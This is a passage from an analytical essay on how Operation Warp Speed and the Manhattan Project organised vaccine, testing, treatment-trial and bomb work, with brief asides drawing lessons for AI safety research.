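The modern legal tool is the Defense Production Act of 1950. Besides letting the government have its orders filled first, the act can protect companies from antitrust claims when they cooperate under a government-approved agreement. The Justice Department can also review a plan in advance. In July 2020 it told six drug companies, including Eli Lilly and AstraZeneca, that it would not challenge their plan to share information about factories and materials for COVID-19 antibody treatments. The plan did not allow them to exchange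 prices. AI companies that want to share safety findings face similar legal uncertainty.

### Building vaccine factories before the results

At-risk manufacturing saves time because a company can build a factory while it is still testing the product. Suppose the factory will take *M* months to build and certify, and the vaccine is *M′* months from approval. A company that waits for approval will have its first doses after *M + M′* months. If it starts building now, it will have them after whichever period is longer. The time saved is therefore the shorter of the two:

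*T = min(M, M′)*.

If a factory takes six months to build and approval is nine months away, starting construction now instead of after approval saves six months. If approval is only three months away, it saves three. A government that waits to build until a vaccine looks certain to succeed will therefore save little time.

Building early wastes money only if the vaccine fails, because a successful company would have built the factory anyway. Let *p* be the chance of success, *K* the cost of the factory and *v* the value of each month gained. Early building is worthwhile if

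*p × v × T > (1 − p) × K*.

If a factory costs $1 billion, its vaccine has a 20 per cent chance of success and building early would gain three months, the expected waste is $800 million. Building early is worthwhile if each month gained is worth at least $1.33 billion. The threshold is higher if other vaccines are likely to arrive at the same time, since the factory would then add to the supply instead of providing the first doses. It is lower if the company can use the factory for something else after a failure.

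Operation Warp Speed paid for factory work during the trials, and companies made millions of doses before approval. D'Souza and colleagues report that the Army Corps of Engineers oversaw factory expansions and the State Department sped up visas for engineers and technicians. Military aircraft carried important machinery. Because federal staff worked inside the factories, officials could deal with shortages before companies missed deliveries.

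This closeness also had risks. D'Souza and colleagues note in an earlier draft that, in ordinary times, the government may keep its distance from companies to avoid corruption or the appearance of it. Staff who spend every day helping a factory succeed may also find it harder to say that the factory should stop.

Early money could not remove every delay. Ahuja and colleagues explain that regulators must approve each plant separately, and that changing suppliers can mean certifying the process again. Pfizer's mRNA vaccine was technically easier to make than older types, but the technology was so new that Pfizer had to build and manage new facilities itself. A written method is often not enough for another plant to make the same product. AstraZeneca could license its vaccine to factories around the world, but differences between those factories caused errors in its trials and delayed approval.

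Pfizer and Moderna had each agreed to deliver 200 million doses by March 2021, and both struggled to meet the deadline. That month, Merck, which had given up on its own COVID-19 vaccines, agreed to help make Johnson & Johnson's in a rare deal between rivals that the government arranged. The government also used the Defense Production Act to help equip two of Merck's plants.

### What three months were worth

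Ahuja and colleagues estimate that three months were worth $390 billion to the United States. They compare the capacity the country had ordered with the same capacity arriving later. They also calculate the benefit of the larger capacity they had recommended based on their model.

| Scenario | First deliveries | Courses per month | 70% of Americans vaccinated by | Benefit compared with waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
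| Companies build after approval | 1 April 2021 | 37.5 million | October 2021 | – |
| Capacity actually ordered | 1 January 2021 | 37.5 million | July 2021 | $390 billion |
| Capacity the model recommended | 1 January 2021 | 87.5 million | March 2021 | $557 billion |

The first two scenarios differ only in their starting date, so by this estimate, each month gained is worth about $130 billion, nearly a hundred times the threshold in the factory example.

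Several assumptions make the estimate too low. The economists consider three months a very ambitious time for building factories after approval, so waiting could have caused greater losses. They also assumed that treatments and other measures would halve the harm by the time vaccines arrived, which they later called too optimistic. They spread an assumed 200,000 deaths a month across the world by population, which gives the United States about 8,500 a month, whereas COVID-19 killed more than 80,000 Americans in January 2021 alone. Most of the estimated benefit therefore comes from avoiding economic losses.

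Other assumptions make the estimate too high. The 37.5 million courses include vaccine from AstraZeneca, which the US never authorized. The model also assumes that all the harm ends once 70 per cent of people are vaccinated, but only about half of Americans were fully vaccinated at the end of July 2021, and new variants kept spreading even where vaccination rates were high.

The $390 billion is also the value of all the early building, and only part of it can be credited to OWS. Pfizer built capacity at its own risk and would probably have built some even without its purchase contract. But even a tenth of the estimate, $39 billion, would exceed the highest figure that officials have given for the programme's whole cost, so the case for early building does not depend on the exact number.

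### Who waited when vaccines came first

By the end of 2020, OWS had used the Defense Production Act 18 times to put orders for vaccine supplies ahead of other orders. The act protected suppliers from claims by customers whose deliveries were late as a result. Much of the harm from these delays fell on those customers and, eventually, their patients.

One of them was Horizon Therapeutics, which sold Tepezza, a drug for an eye disease that can cause pain, double vision and sometimes loss of sight. Another company, Catalent, filled the vials. In December 2020 Horizon announced that Catalent had to use the production slots reserved for Tepezza to make COVID-19 vaccines, and patients would face a shortage. Supplies did not resume until the spring. Other drug makers complained of long waits for filters and the disposable bags that line production tanks.

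Vaccine makers abroad had similar complaints. In April 2021 Adar Poonawalla, the head of the Serum Institute of India, publicly asked President Joe Biden to lift what he called an embargo on raw material exports. The United States had not formally banned these exports, but foreign buyers could have to wait while suppliers filled rated American orders.

Putting vaccines first was still defensible, since a short delay in vaccination could harm far more people than a shortage of one specialized drug. But the government did not have a complete list of the medicines it was delaying. Before issuing a rating, it could have asked the supplier which orders would be delayed and made exceptions for patients who could not wait.

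A larger supply would have reduced the need for such choices. Ahuja and colleagues modelled how easily the world could expand vaccine capacity. In their pessimistic case, 1 per cent more capacity requires a 3 per cent higher payment. In their optimistic case, it requires only 0.75 per cent more, and the net benefit to the world is about twice as large. They recommend stockpiling materials and building spare capacity for important supplies before the next pandemic. Pfizer argued in 2020 that it could have expanded sooner with earlier investment in its supply chain.

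### The contamination at Emergent's Baltimore plant

The most serious manufacturing failure happened at a Baltimore factory run by Emergent BioSolutions, a contract manufacturer that had received federal money since 2012 to keep the plant ready for emergencies such as a pandemic. In June 2020 the government gave the company a $628 million order, mainly to reserve space there for COVID-19 vaccines. The plant made the active ingredient for both the Johnson & Johnson and the AstraZeneca vaccines.

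An OWS official warned the same month that Emergent did not have enough trained staff and would need close monitoring. In early 2021, material from the AstraZeneca vaccine contaminated about 15 million doses' worth of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine. Quality checks found the problem before anyone received a dose from the batch. Production stopped in April, after Food and Drug Administration inspectors found poor cleaning, inadequate training and other faults.

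The government put Johnson & Johnson in charge of making its own vaccine at the plant and moved AstraZeneca's production elsewhere. Production resumed in July, and the government and Emergent ended their contract in November. Congressional investigators reported in 2022 that poor quality control at Emergent had led to the destruction of nearly 400 million doses' worth of vaccine.

Johnson & Johnson had an authorized vaccine, but the factory was not fit to make it. The danger in at-risk manufacturing is usually that a good factory will have no approved product to make. The failure did little damage to the US vaccination campaign because most Americans could still get an mRNA vaccine. It did more harm to countries that were waiting for American exports.

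The damage was larger because OWS had put both of its viral-vector vaccines in one plant. They had different developers and trials, so their risks looked separate, but they shared a building and a workforce. Two plants would have cost more and needed more trained staff, who were scarce, but a mistake at one would not have stopped production of both vaccines.

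## Judging which bets have worked

OWS paid for factories and doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. Backing six vaccines could help only if someone quickly found out which ones worked, using a method that doctors and the public would trust. D'Souza and colleagues observe that vaccines ran into fewer problems than COVID-19 treatments and tests, which the government mostly handled outside OWS. All three efforts took place in the same pandemic, so comparing them gives some idea of which arrangements help a programme find out what works.

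### A pass mark set in advance

A trial's endpoint is the outcome chosen in advance to judge whether a product works. The main endpoint in the OWS vaccine trials was symptomatic COVID-19 confirmed by a laboratory test. In June 2020 the FDA said it expected a vaccine to prevent at least half of such cases. Companies therefore knew the standard months before they had results, an advantage that alignment researchers still lack.

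Pfizer and Moderna each gave about half their volunteers the vaccine and half a placebo, then waited to see who fell ill in ordinary life. A vaccine's efficacy is the share of illness it prevents:

*efficacy = 1 − (risk of illness with the vaccine ÷ risk with the placebo)*.

A trial like this can finish only when enough people have fallen ill, so a larger trial finishes sooner. Suppose 1 per cent of unvaccinated people catch the disease every two months. A placebo group of 15,000 would have 150 cases after two months, while a group of 1,500 would take 20 months to reach that number.

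| | Pfizer and BioNTech | Moderna |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | About 43,500 | About 30,400 |
| Cases in the vaccine group | 8 | 11 |
| Cases in the placebo group | 162 | 185 |
| Efficacy | 95% | 94% |

If the vaccines had done nothing, the cases would have split roughly evenly between the two groups. The actual split was uneven enough to see without sophisticated statistics.

The companies also saved time before these large trials began. One told GAO that it reviewed mid-stage results in three weeks before starting the final trial, instead of the usual six months or so. Every company that had started its final trial by January 2021 did so before finishing its first, small safety trial. The FDA let companies rely partly on earlier data from other vaccines built on the same platform. These shortcuts left some questions open. One company had no time to find the lowest effective dose, so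 it chose the dose most likely to work.

OWS wanted the trials to use the same rules, but it only partly succeeded. Moderna, for example, started counting cases 14 days after the second dose and Pfizer after seven, and they defined symptoms slightly differently. These differences hardly mattered because both vaccines prevented about 95 per cent of cases, but they would have made it harder to choose between two vaccines with middling results.

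One joint trial would have avoided the problem. D'Souza and colleagues point out that several vaccines can share a single placebo group. With 15,000 people in each group, four separate trials need 120,000 volunteers, while a joint trial needs 75,000. But the vaccines were ready for large trials at different times, so a joint trial might have delayed the first ones.

### A board that could see the results first

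During a trial, neither the company nor the volunteers are supposed to know who received the vaccine, so a data and safety monitoring board checks whether it is harming people or has already been shown to work. Companies usually have a separate board for each trial, but the US government appointed a single board of 11 experts from four countries for the COVID-19 vaccine trials it funded. None had financial ties to a company developing a COVID-19 vaccine. *Data and Safety Monitoring of COVID-19 Vaccine Clinical Trials*, by board members Joffe, Babiker and colleagues, describes how the board worked.

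Independent statisticians showed the board the results for each group in a closed session. The board then made a recommendation to a small committee of officials and company representatives. The company learned the results only if the board thought they were strong enough to act on. The company therefore could not stop the trial when the results happened to look good, or change the rules in response to them.

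The board also pressed companies to check their results at similar points. Some had planned to check continuously after the first few cases, while others planned one or two checks after a fixed number of cases. Checking more often makes it more likely that a vaccine will appear to work by chance, so each check needs a stricter threshold. Joffe and colleagues considered all the companies' plans statistically valid, but asked for one or two checks in every trial so that the vaccines would face a similar standard that the public could understand.

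Having one board oversee several trials also helped with safety. When European doctors reported blood clots after the AstraZeneca vaccine, the board could look for the same problem in its other trials.

AstraZeneca's US vaccine trial is the clearest example of why the judges should be independent. In March 2021 the company announced that the vaccine was 79 per cent effective. The trial's independent monitoring board objected that the company had relied on outdated figures, and within days AstraZeneca published a revised figure of 76 per cent. The difference was small, but the company had been able to choose its own cut-off date and had chosen one that made the vaccine look better.

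Pfizer's trial had a separate board because OWS did not fund it, but that board was also independent, and the FDA accepted the trial's endpoint. The result was just as convincing as those of the trials that shared a board, so sharing one was useful but not essential.

### The wait for safety data

President Trump wanted a vaccine before the election on 3 November 2020. In August he accused a "deep state" at the FDA of delaying vaccines, and in September he suggested one could be ready by Election Day (Medical Xpress, 2021). The FDA's commissioner, Stephen Hahn, had also said he was willing to authorize a vaccine before its final trial was complete. Some prominent scientists feared the agency would give in.

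The FDA instead decided to require a median of two months' safety data after the last dose, which meant following at least half the volunteers for that long. According to Citeline's *US FDA’s Two-Month Safety Window For COVID Vaccines Based On Adverse Events*, Moncef Slaoui said that about 90 per cent of side effects from other vaccines had appeared within 42 days. Trump criticized the standard hours later. The White House held up the guidance for about two weeks, until the FDA published the requirement in a briefing for its outside advisers on 6 October. The guidance came out the same day.

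The rule made authorization before the election practically impossible. Pfizer announced on 9 November that its vaccine was more than 90 per cent effective, and applied for authorization on 20 November, once it had the safety data. Counting from that announcement, the rule delayed the application by 11 days at most. The FDA authorized the vaccine on 11 December, the day after its advisers discussed the evidence in public.

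Two months was still much less than the six months of data the FDA normally expects for a full licence. Even a very large trial can also miss a rare side effect. If none of 20,000 vaccinated people has a particular reaction, its true rate could be as high as about one in 7,000. One person vaccinated in the Janssen trial developed an unusual blood clot. The board reviewed the case and agreed that the trial could resume, and no other participant had the same problem. More cases appeared after authorization, when millions of people had received the vaccine, and the government paused its use for ten days.

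### How one faulty kit held up American testing

In January 2020 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main federal public health agency, began developing a test for the new virus. The CDC customarily designed the first test for a new disease and sent kits to public laboratories around the country. The FDA authorized the CDC's kit on 4 February. Within days, several laboratories reported that they could not get it to work.

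The CDC gave the job of developing its first COVID-19 test kit to a research laboratory with two or three scientists and a budget of at most $300,000 a year, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *CDC's Internal Control Weaknesses Led to Its Initial COVID-19 Test Kit Failure* (2023). The laboratory had no written procedures for making a test kit. Its lead scientist asked for about 20 extra staff and got about 13, some of them part-time. Under time pressure, another CDC laboratory made the test's ingredients and copies of viral material at the same time, which it normally avoided because one could contaminate the other. The CDC shipped the kits before it had finished checking their quality, and CDC investigators later could not rule out contamination.

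The CDC's first test kit was faulty, which is normal in a rush, and the agency had a working one by the end of February. The greater problem was that almost nobody else could test in the meantime. Fortune (2020) reported that only 12 laboratories in the country could do so until the last week of February. University and hospital laboratories knew how to make their own tests, but the emergency declaration of 31 January had subjected those tests to closer FDA review than usual. On 29 February, the FDA finally let these laboratories start testing before the review was complete.

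For weeks, the CDC also recommended tests only for people who had travelled to an affected area or been in contact with a known case. Doctors therefore had little chance of finding infections that were already spreading locally.

### South Korea clears private kits

On 27 January, when South Korea had four known cases, its health officials called more than 20 medical companies to a meeting at Seoul's main railway station. The officials asked the companies for a test immediately and promised quick approval. Dawn's *How South Korea trounced US in race to test people for coronavirus* (2020), a Reuters report, says that the authorities published their test methods so that companies could work faster. The authorities announced approval of the first private kit on 4 February, the same day the FDA authorized the CDC's test, and cleared a second kit on 12 February.

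At first only one company's test kit worked, so South Korea might have been stuck as well if it had relied on a different one. The government cleared kits after brief checks, then compared laboratories' results on an initial set of patient samples with its own. By mid-March nearly 100 laboratories could run the tests.

By 17 March the United States had tested about 125 people per million, according to COVID Tracking Project figures in a New York Times chart that Desdemona Despair reposted. South Korea had carried out more than 5,000 tests per million. The figures are not quite comparable because one person can have several tests, but the roughly 60,000 tests that US officials reported at the time come to only about 180 per million.

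The gap soon narrowed. A week later both countries had done about 300,000 tests, or one for every 170 South Koreans and one for every 1,090 Americans, according to WABE's *U.S. Testing Still Isn’t Close To What South Korea Has Done*. Business Insider's *One chart shows how many coronavirus tests per capita have been completed* shows that the United States had roughly caught up per head by the time it had tested nearly 4 million people. The delay mattered because it came in February, when there were still few enough cases to trace.

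South Korea had other advantages besides private kits. A 2015 outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus, had infected 186 people there and killed 38. The government was heavily criticized, and the country later changed its law to allow almost immediate approval of tests in an emergency. Many of its early COVID-19 cases also belonged to one church in Daegu, which gave officials an obvious place to look for more. Germany is a useful comparison because it had no comparable experience with MERS. It had many independent laboratories that could test early, and was doing more than 100,000 tests a week by mid-March.

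Opening the market to more tests also had drawbacks. Hahn argued that a wildly inaccurate test would be worse than none, and he had some reason to worry. Many poor tests reached the American market after the FDA relaxed its rules, and Fierce Biotech's *Inspector general finds FDA's early COVID diagnostic policies* reports that government investigators later blamed the agency's early policies. South Korea's approach of letting several companies supply tests and then checking their results seems better than either American extreme.

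### One British trial and many American ones

Treatment research had the opposite problem. By the spring of 2020, American hospitals and universities had started many trials, most of them too small to settle anything. Adam, Dunsmore and colleagues (2024) describe "hundreds of well-intentioned but poorly coordinated and underpowered studies" in *The future is now*. They helped organize the partnership the government set up in response, so they had reason to favour coordination, but pooling patients into fewer, larger trials does increase statistical power.

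Dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths among hospital patients from 25.7 to 22.9 per cent, a difference of 2.8 percentage points. In a trial with 100 patients in each group, chance alone would typically shift the difference by about six points, too much for the trial to reliably detect the benefit. Britain's RECOVERY trial detected it by comparing 2,104 patients who received the drug with 4,321 who did not, which reduced the typical effect of chance to about one point.

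RECOVERY worked through the National Health Service, the public system that runs most British hospitals. Researchers at Oxford wrote one simple protocol, and the country's chief medical officers urged hospitals to use it. A doctor entered a few details on a website, which assigned the patient at random to usual care or to one of several drugs. The main outcome was whether the patient was alive 28 days later, which the researchers could often learn from existing health records. Because all the drugs shared one usual-care group, the trial needed fewer patients, and the researchers could add or drop a drug without starting a new trial.

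The RECOVERY trial enrolled its first patient on 19 March 2020, nine days after the researchers submitted the protocol, according to *Effects of rapid recruitment and dissemination on Covid-19 mortality*. On 5 June they announced that hydroxychloroquine did not help. Eleven days later they announced that dexamethasone reduced COVID-19 deaths. It was the first drug shown to do so in a randomized trial, according to Sirkis, Jones and Bowden (2022) in *Should RECOVERY have used response adaptive randomisation?*

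The American partnership, Accelerating COVID-19 Therapeutic Interventions and Vaccines (ACTIV), began in April 2020. It brought together the National Institutes of Health (NIH), other agencies and drug companies. Its experts considered more than 800 possible treatments and chose 37.

| | RECOVERY | ACTIV treatment trials |
|---|---|---|
| Design | One protocol | 11 protocols |
| Patients | More than 45,000 by 2022 | More than 26,000 |
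| First patient | March 2020 | August 2020 |
| First result | June 2020 | October 2020 |
| Found helpful | Dexamethasone, tocilizumab, baricitinib | Full-dose heparin for moderately ill hospital patients, jointly with other trials |
| Found not to help | Hydroxychloroquine, lopinavir-ritonavir, azithromycin, convalescent plasma and others | Ivermectin, fluvoxamine, an early antibody drug in hospital patients and others |

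ACTIV took roughly 12 weeks from its first patient to its first result, about as long as RECOVERY, which took 11. ACTIV fell behind earlier, during the four months it spent choosing drugs, writing protocols and organizing hospitals that did not belong to one system.

Part of that delay arose because ACTIV had the harder task of also testing new drugs that companies had to supply, while RECOVERY started with familiar drugs that hospitals already had. The United States could also run a good trial quickly. An NIH trial of the antiviral remdesivir began in February, enrolled just over 1,000 patients and reported in April that the drug shortened recovery by several days. The trial did not show a clear effect on deaths.

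Weak evidence also made it harder for the FDA to resist authorizing bad treatments. It authorized hydroxychloroquine for emergency use in March 2020 without a good trial, then withdrew the authorization on 15 June, ten days after the RECOVERY trial found no benefit. In August it authorized convalescent plasma, the antibody-rich part of recovered patients' blood, and its commissioner, Stephen Hahn, had to apologize for exaggerating the benefit. RECOVERY later found that plasma did not reduce deaths. In November, GAO criticized the FDA for not consistently publishing its scientific reviews of emergency products. For vaccines, the FDA had announced a standard in advance and large trials were about to report results, and it kept to that standard.

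### The contest for better tests

NIH approached testing differently from the CDC. On 29 April 2020 it launched Rapid Acceleration of Diagnostics (RADx) with $1.5 billion from Congress. The best-known part was a contest for companies and university teams with ideas for faster or easier tests.

The contest eliminated teams in stages. Experts spent about a week questioning each promising team about its technology, business and ability to manufacture. Teams that passed got a small amount of money and about a month to show that their test worked. A centre in Atlanta also tested devices itself, so NIH did not have to rely on the companies' own data. NIH paid for larger studies and factories only after these checks. By the end of July, NIH had received more than 600 full applications, admitted about 30 projects to the first funded stage and awarded seven companies a total of $249 million to expand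 production.

In December 2020 the FDA authorized the first COVID-19 test that Americans could buy without a prescription and use entirely at home. It came from Ellume, an Australian company that RADx had supported. The companies in the programme eventually won dozens of FDA authorizations and made well over a billion tests. Some would have succeeded without RADx, so these totals overstate its effect.

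RADx also had weaknesses. In 2021 Ellume recalled about two million tests because too many gave false positives. The contest was better at creating tests than at sustaining their production. When vaccines arrived, demand fell and manufacturers cut back, and home tests were scarce when the Omicron variant spread that December. A long-term purchase contract might have kept more capacity ready.

RADx came too late to help with the testing failure of February 2020, but it suggests that the United States had alternatives to the CDC's method, since many of the necessary companies and laboratories already existed.

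### When to share a trial and when to open the field

The countries differed in too many ways for these comparisons to measure exactly what each arrangement was worth. Britain helps separate the effects of the arrangement from those of the country, because it did well at clinical trials but badly at early testing. Its health service made it possible to organize many hospitals around one question in the RECOVERY trial. But Britain relied on a few public laboratories for most early testing, and on 12 March 2020 the government stopped testing people with mild symptoms outside hospital because it lacked capacity.

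A monopoly on making tests is dangerous because a second working test kit is useful even if its makers don't cooperate with the first team. Treatment trials, however, are wasteful without coordination. A second small drug trial may add almost nothing if it measures a different outcome from the first, and it uses up patients whom a larger trial needs.

Even in testing, a central authority had plenty to do. South Korea's government called in the companies, published the methods and checked the results. The RECOVERY trial set its question and endpoint centrally, but doctors at more than 170 hospitals enrolled the patients. Both RECOVERY and the World Health Organization's separate Solidarity trial found no benefit from hydroxychloroquine or lopinavir-ritonavir. A second large trial is worth paying for because a design mistake in a single trial could mislead doctors everywhere.

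## Whether the hybrid design explains the speed

The Manhattan Project and Operation Warp Speed both worked quickly, and both combined central direction with work by independent organizations, but this does not prove that the combination made them fast. A single government laboratory or a group of uncoordinated companies might have done as well with the same science, money and fear. The hybrid design explains the speed only to the extent that it saved time compared with those alternatives.

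### How long the two programmes took

| Step | Manhattan Project | Months after warning | Operation Warp Speed | Months after warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First warning | Einstein writes to Roosevelt, 2 August 1939 | 0 | China reports unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan, 31 December 2019 | 0 |
| Decision | Roosevelt approves a bomb project, 19 January 1942 | 29½ | Trump announces the programme, 15 May 2020 | 4½ |
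| Command in place | Groves, 17 September 1942 | 37½ | Slaoui and Perna, 15 May 2020 | 4½ |
| First large contracts | DuPont agrees to build a plutonium separation plant, 3 October 1942 | 38 | Janssen, 30 March 2020 | 3 |
| First proven result | Test in New Mexico, 16 July 1945 | 71½ | Pfizer's trial result, 9 November 2020 | 10½ |
| Use at scale | Hiroshima, 6 August 1945 | 72 | 100 million US doses given, mid-March 2021 | 14½ |

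Whether the hybrid design explains the speed depends heavily on the starting date used. The first atomic bomb test came six years after Einstein's letter, but only two years and ten months after Groves's appointment. Operation Warp Speed had its first successful vaccine less than six months after its launch.

The date of the decision to build the bomb is also debatable. The Department of Energy's *Timeline of Events* puts Roosevelt's approval in January 1942, when he returned a report to Bush with a handwritten note in which he wrote "OK" and told Bush to keep the report in his own safe. Roosevelt did not approve detailed plans for the production plants until December. Gosling (2010) argues in *The Manhattan Project* that no single decision created the project, because each step followed from earlier and smaller ones.

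Vaccines at least have a normal pace to compare with. GAO puts typical development at about ten years or longer. But that time usually includes early research, and much of the early research behind the COVID-19 vaccines was finished before the pandemic began. GAO also found that the OWS companies mostly followed traditional practices and saved time by overlapping steps, such as animal studies and human trials.

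### What was ready before the clock started

German chemists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, almost four years before Groves took command. By March 1940 American physicists had shown that uranium-235 was the form that split most readily. Private foundations paid for most of the American research in those years, and the government made its first contribution, $6,000, in February 1940.

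The decisive push came from Britain. Two reviews by the National Academy of Sciences, in May and July 1941, supported more uranium research but gave Bush no assurance that a weapon would be ready in time for the war. Days after the second review, Bush and Conant received a draft report from a British committee codenamed MAUD. It estimated that ten kilograms of uranium-235 would make an enormous explosion, that existing aircraft could carry the bomb, and that it could be ready in about two years. Bush took these findings to Roosevelt in October without waiting for a third American review.

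Earlier science had shown the Americans that a bomb was possible, but they still had to find out which way of making the fissile material would work. The British report gave them a reason to build the bomb but was a poor guide to production. It recommended gaseous diffusion and dismissed the other main methods, including plutonium. The American diffusion plant did not start production until March 1945, so a programme that followed the report's advice might have had no bomb that summer.

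The vaccine makers had more earlier research to build on. Researchers had studied coronaviruses closely since the SARS outbreak of 2002 and 2003. In 2005, Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman at the University of Pennsylvania reported a chemical change that stopped mRNA from setting off a damaging immune reaction. Later, while working on the MERS virus, government and university scientists learned how to hold the spike protein in the shape that the immune system needs to recognize.

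Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the new virus on 11 January 2020. Moderna and the National Institutes of Health settled on a vaccine design two days later, and the first volunteer received the vaccine on 16 March, before OWS existed. A draft of D'Souza and Snyder's *Can Operation Warp Speed Serve as a Model for Accelerating Innovations Beyond Covid Vaccines?* lists the SARS epidemic and decades of investment in mRNA among the conditions the programme depended on.

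Radar had a similar head start. MIT's laboratory began its research on 10 November 1940 and was testing radar sets on the roof by January. It could move that fast because a British mission had just brought over the cavity magnetron, a device that produces powerful microwaves. Gross and Sampat call the magnetron the cornerstone of the American radar programme.

Earlier science was necessary in all these cases, but it cannot fully explain the speed, because other countries had it too. Germany discovered fission and Britain wrote the MAUD report, but neither built a bomb during the war.

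### Money and fear

Money is an obvious difference between the countries that knew about fission. The United States spent about $2.2 billion on the bomb, while common estimates put German spending at about 8 million Reichsmarks, or roughly $2 million. Britain had good physicists and the best early plan, but it could not afford the plants while fighting for survival. It accepted American leadership and sent scientists to the Manhattan Project.

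The effects of money and design are hard to separate, because the most useful parts of the design were expensive. Parallel bets and at-risk manufacturing both require a funder that can afford to waste most of what it spends. By 15 October 2020, before any of its vaccines had a final result, OWS had committed more than $10 billion to six candidates. That required a large budget, but a purely centralized programme with the same budget could also have done it, at least in principle.

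Large budgets also fail when nobody knows how to solve the problem. In April 1984 the US health secretary, Margaret Heckler, said she hoped to have an AIDS vaccine ready for testing in about two years. Over the next four decades, governments, universities and companies spent billions of dollars on HIV vaccines, often in well-coordinated networks of laboratories and trial sites, but no country licensed one.

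Fear made it easier to spend money and recruit people. The Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb* describes how the problem changed after Pearl Harbor from "too little money and no deadlines" to plenty of money and too little time. Gross and Sampat add that the United States conscripted more than 10 million men, so nearly every scientist had a friend or relative in uniform. This personal connection to the war motivated scientists in a way that contracts could not have.

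But fear alone was not enough to organize the work. The Army took responsibility for building the bomb plants in June 1942, six months after Pearl Harbor, and the project then lost much of the summer. Its first commander, Colonel James Marshall, put off buying a site in Tennessee that the scientists considered excellent, and he struggled to get a high enough priority for scarce materials. Groves, appointed in September, acted to buy the site within two days and soon had a better priority rating. The science, the budget and the war had hardly changed since June.

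This is some of the best evidence that organization mattered, because so little else changed at the same time. But it supports having a strong commander more than it supports the hybrid design, since a purely centralized programme could also have had a leader like Groves.

The fear of a German bomb also faded before the work was done. An Allied intelligence mission found in late 1944 that Germany was nowhere near having one, yet the Manhattan Project did not slow down. By then it had its plants and staff, and the United States was still at war with Japan.

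### An easy target and good luck

COVID-19 was a much easier target for a vaccine than HIV. Most people who catch COVID-19 recover, which shows that the immune system can defeat the virus and that a vaccine only has to prepare the immune system to do so. Almost nobody's immune system clears HIV, so researchers have almost no examples of a successful immune response to copy.

The results from other countries support this explanation. By the end of 2021 the World Health Organization had approved COVID-19 vaccines from China and India for emergency use, as well as several from the United States and Europe. Their developers used different technologies and worked under very different arrangements. If nearly every arrangement produced a vaccine, the hybrid design can't have been necessary to produce one.

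Not every company succeeded. The German company CureVac also used mRNA, and the German government had invested €300 million in it. In June 2021 CureVac announced that its vaccine was only about 47 per cent effective. The company had left out the chemical change that Karikó and Weissman discovered, and it used a low dose. Merck abandoned two vaccines. A government that had backed only one of these companies would have got no successful vaccine for its money, which is a point in favour of backing several at once even when the target is fairly easy.

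The bomb was a different kind of target. The physics was sound, and the uranium weapon was so simple that Los Alamos did not test it before Hiroshima. The difficulty was making the material, which was mostly an engineering problem. Money and organization help solve engineering problems much more reliably than they help fill gaps in basic knowledge.

Luck affected how quickly the vaccines arrived. Pfizer had planned to look at its results once 62 volunteers had fallen ill, but infections rose so fast in the autumn of 2020 that it had 94 cases by the time it checked. Slower spread would have delayed the vaccine. It was also fortunate that the first two mRNA vaccines to finish trials were about 95 per cent effective, when the FDA had asked for only 50 per cent.

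The Manhattan Project had bad luck as well as good, since it had to abandon the plutonium gun in 1944. Even so, the test came only about two weeks after the first half of 1945, which Bush had given Roosevelt in December 1942 as the earliest realistic date. Earlier forecasts had been too hopeful, including MAUD's two years and Bush's suggestion in March 1942 that a bomb might be ready in 1944. One good forecast after several bad ones doesn't rule out luck, but it makes a very lucky run less likely.

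### The vaccine that came first

Pfizer and BioNTech are the strongest counterexample to the claim that OWS made vaccine development fast. They agreed to work together in March 2020, before the programme existed. Pfizer refused US development money and said it had put about $2 billion of its own at risk. It was still the first company to have a final result and the first to win US authorization. In November 2020 Pfizer's head of vaccine research, Kathrin Jansen, said the company had never been part of Warp Speed. A spokesperson then clarified that Pfizer was taking part as a supplier.

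Pfizer and BioNTech did have some public support. The US purchase order from July gave Pfizer a guaranteed customer, and Germany gave BioNTech a grant. But the German government announced the grant in September, seven weeks after the final trial had begun, so the money can hardly explain the early progress. At most, the expectation of public support made the companies bolder.

Moderna makes a useful comparison because it used nearly the same technology and depended on federal help.

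| | Pfizer and BioNTech | Moderna |
|---|---|---|
| Company before 2020 | One of the world's largest drug makers, with a smaller partner | No product on the market |
| Final trial began | 27 July 2020 | 27 July 2020 |
| First result | 9 November 2020 | 16 November 2020 |
| US authorization | 11 December 2020 | 18 December 2020 |

The Moderna and Pfizer-BioNTech vaccines started their final trials on the same day and were authorized a week apart. Moderna would almost certainly have been slower without federal support, which helped a small company keep pace with Pfizer, one of the largest drug companies.

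That made a large difference to supply. By mid-2021 Pfizer had provided about 55 per cent of the doses given in the United States, Moderna about 40 per cent and Janssen the rest. If Pfizer had been the only supplier and had delivered no more than it did, Americans would have had about 55 doses for every 100 they received. This comparison exaggerates the effect of OWS a little, since Moderna would have made some vaccine without the programme and Pfizer might have sold more.

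In November 2020, Pfizer halved its worldwide production target for the year from 100 million doses to 50 million, partly because raw materials had been slow to arrive. A rich company could develop a vaccine by itself, but it could not make its suppliers expand quickly. So OWS probably made the hundred-millionth American vaccination happen much sooner, but had little effect on when the first one happened.

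### Other countries' bombs

Three other countries' programmes help test how much the design of the Manhattan Project mattered.

| Programme | Start of the main effort | First test | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Groves takes command, September 1942 | July 1945 | 2 years 10 months |
| Soviet Union | Special Committee under Lavrentiy Beria, August 1945 | August 1949 | 4 years |
| Britain | Secret cabinet committee decision, January 1947 | October 1952 | 5 years 9 months |
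| Germany | Army takes up uranium research, 1939 | None | – |

The Soviet programme was almost entirely centralized. The state set the goal, paid for the work, owned every laboratory and factory, and used prisoners to build many of the sites. Stalin put Beria, his former chief of secret police, in charge two weeks after Hiroshima. A small research effort had begun in 1943 under the physicist Igor Kurchatov, so the four years in the table leave out some early work, as the American figure does.

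Soviet scientists also had the American design. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team, gave Soviet agents a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was essentially a copy. Historians usually estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union one or two years, but it could not relieve the Soviet programme's worst shortage, which was uranium ore.

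The Soviet bomb shows that a hybrid design was not necessary. But Beria's scientists already knew that a bomb would work, which materials to use and how to put them together. Much of the value of having several independent performers comes from discovering such things, so a purely centralized programme is at much less of a disadvantage when someone else has already made the mistakes.

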